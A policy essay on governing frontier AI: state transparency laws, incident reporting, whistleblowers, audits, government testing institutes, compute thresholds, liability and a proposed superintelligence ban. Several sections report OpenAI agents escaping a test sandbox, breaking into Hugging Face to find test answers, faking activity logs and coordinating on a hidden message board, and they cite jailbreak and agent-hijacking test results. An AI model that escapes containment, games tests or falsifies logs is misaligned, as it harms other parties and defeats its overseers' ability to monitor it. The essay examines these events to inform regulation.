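Officials cannot prepare for AI systems they know nothing about, and most of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them. A government can require those companies to publish their safety plans, send it confidential reports and notify it of accidents. It can also protect whistleblowers, require independent audits, or hire its own staff to test the models. Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" relies heavily on measures like these.

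Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. So a fair test of all these measures is whether officials now know things they otherwise wouldn't.

### From a federal rule to state laws

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The reports would have covered the company's training plans, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. The legal basis was an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

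California acted instead, on its second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is mostly about disclosure.

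New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, that summer.

All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. "Large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, have heavier duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so in effect they cover every major developer in the world.

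The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance another way. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

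| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Above 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
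| Report on a new model | Public, by the day of release | Same | Same | To the EU's AI Office, by the day of release |
| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Incidents with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | No quarterly summary |
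| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | No yearly audit, but outside evaluators normally help test the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Companies write their own rules

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

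A company must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then. It must also cover models that only its own staff use and explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

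One objection to the state laws is that they let companies assess their own safety. None of the laws sets a limit on acceptable risk or requires every company to use a particular safeguard. But a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its promises have some legal force. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group could compare the release with those commitments because OpenAI had published them. OpenAI disputed the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, and the dispute could become the first test of SB 53.

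Unfortunately, the same rule gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises very little can hardly break its promises. In a recent index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, the public broadcaster KQED reports in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The new laws may have had nothing to do with that, since competition is reason enough. Still, they would not have prevented it, because they let a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure the changes that companies do not disclose.

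Disclosure can also become a formality if nobody enforces it. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as "large", and a smaller percentage for bigger companies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which is about laws on disclosing training data, argues that a company may rationally prefer a small penalty to publishing something that exposes it to a much larger lawsuit. A company might make the same choice about an embarrassing safety test. A company that lies about its risks also breaks the law, but it faces the same maximum fine.

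The laws also leave a gap for companies with little revenue. The main penalty clauses in all three states cover only large frontier developers. A well-funded company that trains an extremely capable model but sells almost nothing must still report serious incidents, yet those clauses do not let the state fine it for failing to do so. It would make more sense to apply the fines for unreported incidents to every developer above the compute threshold.

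### The reports that stay secret

A company may use a new model internally for months before the public sees it. During that time the model could start to speed up AI research, which worried many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. The states therefore require large developers to send confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California these go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which may show them only to staff who need to know.

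*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate the danger in such a report, because outsiders cannot easily check it without access to the models. The paper nevertheless describes companies' incentives to mislead as weak. It suggests that companies publish redacted versions of the confidential summaries, which would take little extra work because the summaries already exist. This is a good suggestion because a company has more reason to be careful if it expects outside experts to read its claims.

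The public currently sees very little. Californians cannot obtain incident reports through public-records requests. Legislators and the governor may receive them, possibly with parts removed (CalMatters, 2025). The first anonymised public summary is due on 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

The EU has a similar arrangement under the Code, which has companies give the AI Office a detailed report by the time they put a model on the market. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says they must usually update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office may have learned a good deal from these reports, but outsiders can't tell. The AI Office also could not fine anyone until August 2026, so the Code's first year is weak evidence about how companies will behave under pressure.

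### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the agents found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that could reach the internet. They then moved from machine to machine until they got out, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might have the test answers. About 700 agents took part.

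This was the kind of event that a government worried about loss of control would most want to hear about. At a hearing on 10 August, however, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
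- a catastrophic risk, as defined above, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test meant to make it do so.

Nobody was reported hurt, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED says this exclusion expressly covers the type of test OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't appear to apply. According to METR's report, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. It is therefore reasonable to argue that OpenAI should have reported the hack, although the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially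 higher catastrophic risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines would not have changed much. The definition also leaves out some obvious dangers. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's best model and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The EU Code is better because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents in their own right and gives companies five days to report them.

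A narrow definition limits the number of trivial reports, which might otherwise cause an office to miss the important ones. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But it is not trivial when agents escape from a test and attack another company. A separate category for near misses, with a short confidential form, would add little work for companies and let officials learn about problems while they are still small.

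SB 53 therefore did not require the most important disclosures of its first year. Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI then chose to explain it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other incidents that SB 53 did not cover either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant committee in the California Assembly, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Officials may have learned something useful from the confidential summaries, but there is little public evidence that SB 53 has revealed anything new.

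### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem long before it appears in a report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to stop them reporting it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and doesn't have to show that the company broke the law. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

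The protection is strong but covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts. The protection for safety employees also covers only reports to public authorities or people inside the company, not to journalists. Illinois has similar rules but also protects reports to its emergency agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

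A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide, and let them complain to the Labor Department if their employer retaliates. Congress does not seem to have acted on it. In November 2026 Wiener, who had just won a seat in the House of Representatives, still included whistleblower protection among the federal laws he proposed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

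### Outside auditors

Independent audits are the usual remedy when companies assess themselves. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including documents that the public sees only in part, but the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state gets the redacted copy too.

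This will make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it follows its framework. It won't do much about a weak framework, because the auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and kept its own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) aims more broadly for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices.

Recent voluntary investigations show that outsiders can discover a lot, but that a company can easily limit what they investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face hack with OpenAI's permission and found that around 1,200 agents had used a hidden message board before the attack. But OpenAI restricted the investigators to an 18-day period that began on 26 June, weeks after it had noticed the first irregular activity. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards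 had worked or how it had responded, so they could not establish what OpenAI knew and when.

METR had more success with its first comparison of companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models to assess the risks of using them within the company. This gave outsiders a way to check some of the companies' claims about those models. But the four companies could have refused, and other companies don't have to take part.

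### Government testers

Auditors mostly look at records and procedures, while public testing institutes test the models directly. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff give a model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, to see how much harm someone could do with it. They also try to get around its safeguards. If the company agrees, they can run these tests before it releases the model.

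Britain has put much more money into its institute than the United States has. It gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, now CAISI. CAISI also has no law behind it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

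CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows what such a body can learn. When its staff used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The models are old now, but any government office considering them at the time would have wanted to know this.

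CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the weights of those models. But the institutes depend on the goodwill of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to test their unreleased models, because no statute in Britain or the United States gives the institutes a right to do so. The companies have reasons to cooperate, since government testers may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that the companies do not. Still, a company in a hurry can limit access to a few days, and an institute that criticises it too harshly may get less access next time.

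Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, and to fine a company that refuses. This power is most useful for models already on the European market, and much less useful for a model that a Californian company has not released.

### Why this takes years

A government can create an institute in a day, but needs much longer to make it competent. The few people who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at AI companies, and some need security clearances before they can work on weapons-related tests. The institute also has to write tests that companies haven't already trained their models on, and run them on several generations of models before anyone knows what a normal result looks like.

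Building good security also takes time. An unreleased model is worth stealing, and so is a file of reports on the weaknesses of every large AI company in the country. An emergency-management office that plans very well for earthquakes may have no experience protecting either from a foreign intelligence service. If a company expects its secrets to leak, it will put as little as possible in its reports.

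The laws' deadlines show roughly how long the delay is. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and California's first public summary of incidents is due 15 months later. Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026, but the first audit duty does not begin until January 2028, and the state's first summary may not appear until January 2029. If human-level AI arrived in three years, the Illinois system would only just have started to produce results.

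New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. The large developers will pay for it, as they will for administering the Illinois law, so money should be less of a problem than finding the right people. The New York office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements. This power could be valuable if the office uses it to ask about near misses, which the legislature left out.

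### One national law or several state laws?

Companies complain that they will have to follow a different law in every state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state laws an emerging "patchwork" and notes that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes an emerging common model, because the three laws share a core template.

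So far the texts support Davis Wright Tremaine. The thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk are the same, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor meets the strictest version of each main duty. All three states also let companies follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports once the state has recognised one. The complaint would be much stronger if ten more states passed laws with their own definitions.

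Congress has been working on a national version. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, lists familiar duties, including incident reports within 15 days, but the reports would go to CAISI and fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also make CAISI permanent by law and have it certify the organisations that audit AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some in the industry objected to the audits and the data-sharing requirements.

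States worried instead about losing their own laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three. OpenAI proposed something similar in the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the state laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. If that happened, only Congress could correct a weak definition of an incident.

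Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack. According to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill would set "a uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the size of the developer. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and there is no sign that either has approved it.

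Trahan has since been rewriting it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. These changes would fix the worst weaknesses of the state laws if the new definition covers near misses like the Hugging Face hack. Obernolte had not agreed to them by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

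Any bill this Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027, so Trahan will almost certainly have to reintroduce hers. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

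## Can rules be written for a technology that does not exist yet?

The state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to tell officials what they are doing. A law that bans something or requires a particular safeguard has to describe its target much more precisely. Hallquist's first reason for doubt in 2013 was that nobody can be this precise about a machine that does not exist. Legislatures have tried to write such laws for other technologies that did not exist yet, with mixed results.

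### Tape recorders and plastic guns

In the late 1980s record companies feared digital audio tape, which let people copy music without losing quality and then copy the copies. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital audio recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies. Makers had to pay a royalty of 2% on the machines and 3% on blank tapes and discs. In return, people could copy music for their own use without fear of a lawsuit.

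The Act covered machines designed or marketed mainly for copying audio, which left out personal computers. Within a few years people were copying CDs onto hard drives and swapping the files online. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the record companies, holding that the Act did not cover Diamond Multimedia's Rio, a portable music player that took its files from a computer's hard drive. Winter and Bullock think the Act was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

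Poor foresight was only part of the problem. Many homes had computers by 1992, and Diamond told the court that Congress had left computers out as part of a bargain with the computer industry. Legislators who see a technology coming can still write a definition to suit what its makers will accept.

Congress had done better four years earlier. The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 banned guns that a metal detector would miss, although nobody was selling one. It outlaws guns that are harder to detect than a reference object containing 3.7 ounces of steel. In 2013 a Texan published plans for a plastic gun that people could print at home. The Act already covered it, and Congress renewed the law that December. Unlike the 1992 Act, which described a machine, the 1988 Act described the danger (a gun that gets past a detector). Describing the danger is harder with AI, because there is no equivalent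 of the metal detector.

### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would also have covered some expensively modified versions of these models. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

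Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Much of the industry had lobbied against the bill, so this may not have been his only reason. But events soon seemed to prove him right. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it said had cost $5.6 million to train, about an eighteenth of California's threshold. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

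Commentators disputed the $5.6 million mostly because they thought it covered more than DeepSeek had claimed. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research or failed experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over the company's history. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who competes with DeepSeek, wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. So it was wrong to say that a company could catch up with the leading American developers for $6 million.

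For SB 1047, though, the $5.6 million is the right kind of figure, because the bill counted only the cost of the computing used in training. V3 would have fallen far below the bill's $100 million threshold. That would not matter if California wanted to cover the first model with some new and dangerous ability, since V3 was behind the leaders. But if the threshold was meant to cover every model with that ability, it was out of date within months. It would also have missed more of these models over time, because the bill raised it with inflation while the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling.

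### What should a law count?

Legislators favor training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

DeepSeek's V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (a weight that the model uses at each step) and each word fragment of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments:

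6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU threshold. GPT-4 was well above the threshold, but less than two years after its release, a better model fell below it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be between five and fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take an eighth as many in two years.

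A fixed threshold also catches more and more models that nobody is worried about. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, only one or two models were above it. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30. Training compute is also a poor measure of what a model can do if the model improves by spending longer on each answer, or if it is a small model that learns from the answers of large ones.

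The EU's drafters expected some of these problems, and the 10²⁵ threshold matters less than its critics suppose. A company can argue that its model is harmless even though it is above the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below it because of the model's test results or number of users, including after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

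Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold spares start-ups. But it also creates the gap already seen in the state laws, because it can miss well-funded developers that have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence.

Legislatures care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, and a weak test will miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that governments regulate the company instead of the model, for instance once the company spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. This would cover secret models and internal security, and it wouldn't depend on how anyone trains a model. It would miss a small group that modifies a downloaded model.

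Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. This seems right. A threshold that only requires a company to run tests can be quite inaccurate without doing much harm, but one that halts the company's work has to be far more accurate.

### Rules that can survive surprises

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asked when a legislature should settle the details of a law in advance. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know exactly what it forbids, whereas a duty to drive carefully is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what it required. A good rule takes a lot of work to write but only has to be written once, so the work is worthwhile when the same situation comes up thousands of times. By Kaplow's reasoning, detailed rules for frontier AI are not worth the effort,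 because only a few companies train frontier models and each new model raises new problems.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a standard that has lasted. Employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that applies to industrial robots as well as it did to lathes. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain went further and made each operator write a "safety case", a reasoned account of how it controls its major hazards. The regulator must accept the safety case before the platform can operate. The American state laws make companies write something similar for AI, but don't require an official to accept it.

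A system like this depends on the regulator's ability to judge safety cases. Oil engineers already knew a good deal about how platforms catch fire, so an inspector could tell a serious case from a bad one. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of how a very capable AI system might escape control, so a regulator could approve any case that sounds convincing.

Legislatures can also let an agency update a definition. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, which the legislature would have to approve. Congress has to grant federal agencies such powers explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that agencies can no longer interpret ambiguous laws as they see fit.

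A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, protects against rules that outlive their purpose. Its effect depends on politics. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years because Congress did not renew it, but when 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. For AI, setting the date also requires a guess about when the technology will arrive. A ten-year law passed in 2026 would expire two years before Ord's median date for transformative AI. Requiring officials to review the law every two years is safer, even if legislators ignore some of the reviews.

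### If this, then that

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, offers a way to agree on strict measures without agreeing on when they will be needed. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.) Each commitment has a trigger and a response. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help. If the developer can't do this in time, it must delay releasing the model or stop developing it.

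A conditional rule appeals mainly because sceptics can agree to it. Someone who expects no model to trigger it for 30 years will also expect it to cost almost nothing during that time. The rule postpones most of the cost until there is evidence of danger, and in the example of the five-year delay, the cost of a measure mattered far more than the timeline.

The trigger is hard to time, though. Suppose it takes two years to protect a data centre against foreign spies, while models go from harmless to dangerous in one. A company that starts work when the trigger is met will be a year late. Either the trigger has to be a weaker ability that appears earlier, which will sometimes lead to unnecessary work, or the company has to prepare before the trigger is met, which brings back some of the burden the trigger was meant to avoid.

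Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has been met, and so far that has mostly been the developer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4, saying it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule it out. This was cautious, but a company under more pressure could have looked at the same tests and waited for proof. Companies can also rewrite their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause, which is strong evidence against relying on voluntary commitments.

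A law could give the decision to an agency and apply the safeguard unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. Without such a rule, officials may not react, as happened with the milestones that Sarma and colleagues describe. With a written trigger, someone at least has to explain why nothing is being done.

But automating every response would be reckless, because many tests have measured less than their designers hoped. It would be sensible to automate only the least burdensome responses, such as notifying the government and letting outsiders test the model. An official would have to approve the more burdensome ones by a deadline and publish the reasons.

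### Making companies pay

Liability avoids most of the problems of definition, because a court looks at what happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, develops the idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would require developers to carry insurance and make them strictly liable for certain harms from advanced AI, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

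Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions, so Weil proposes charging for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1% chance of causing a minor accident of the same type, such as trying to seize control of a computer network and failing. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, the company expects to pay 1% of that, or $100 million. This equals the expected loss from the catastrophe, so the company has a financial reason to prevent it.

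The numbers in this example are invented, and a real court would need a source for them. A jury that thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion would award $10 million. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages, so Weil's proposal would probably need legislation and might not survive a challenge. A start-up with few assets couldn't pay $10 billion, so Weil wants compulsory insurance. The scheme also wouldn't help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

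Even so, the measure is attractive to a government that doesn't know when human-level AI will come. It costs little if AI remains harmless, and it lets the companies, which know most about their own systems, decide how to make them safer.

### Banning superintelligence

Some people think these designs are all inadequate because they let companies keep working towards a machine that nobody knows how to control. In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit such a machine. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September (S. 5493) and Casar introduced it in the House a day later (H.R. 10538). Both versions went to committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described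 the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

The first of the bill's two main parts is a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

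The second part is a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before starting a new system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

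People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property tied to a violation, and that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled. In a press release published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

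A prosecutor can recognise a nuclear weapon, but the ban's definition of superintelligence is much less clear. It is uncertain whether a system has to beat an average person or the best expert, and who would list the "domains". The sponsors changed the definition at least once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would also have banned human-level AI. The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, but no test can safely show that a machine can overthrow humanity. A court might well refuse to imprison anyone under a definition this vague.

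The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. This is a better approach in principle, because testers can look for particular abilities. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs, so a strict reading of the ban on deception might already prohibit some existing models.

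The compute threshold has the weaknesses described above, but they matter more here because a company that crossed it would have to stop, while the EU requires a company above 10²⁵ operations to assess risks and file reports. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold each year, which would help, but the department might not have the staff to do it well during the pause.

The pause would also last as long as it took to staff the department. The US government already struggles to hire AI experts, so this could easily take three or four years, and a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Sanders's earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, had a similar problem. It would have halted construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, so a divided Congress could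 have prolonged the moratorium indefinitely. A two-year limit, renewable by a vote, would be easier to defend.

### Is it better to ban it in advance?

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI make the most thorough case for stopping in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They argue that companies are on course to build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that a single failure could be irreversible. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to use it. People who aren't yet convinced that a halt is necessary could still support building the switch, a step similar to Winter and Bullock's idea of keeping options open.

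There are good reasons to pass a ban early. If AI begins to automate AI research, a danger might go from obvious to uncontrollable faster than governments can pass a law. A ban is also easier to pass before companies depend on the technology, as Collingridge would have predicted. In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies regularly used them. But that treaty didn't have to restrict other kinds of lasers, and the research that might lead to superintelligence is much harder to separate from research that leads to better medicines or software.

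The pause would also fill the gap in radical optionality, because the most advanced AI could not become entrenched while officials were still learning to regulate it. But the drawbacks of a pause would be very large.

Winter and Bullock argue against a ban on the grounds that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run and that a richer society can spend more on preventing catastrophes. They also think that writing detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them would probably have been foolish. But they accept that regulation becomes necessary once such a technology "is actually under development". Several companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence, and Meta named a division after it in 2025. By Winter and Bullock's own test, some binding rules may already be necessary, though not necessarily a ban.

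Critics also say that a pause in one country would let others take the lead. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department to pursue such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them. Any government's ability to check that others were complying would depend largely on whether it could track AI chips.

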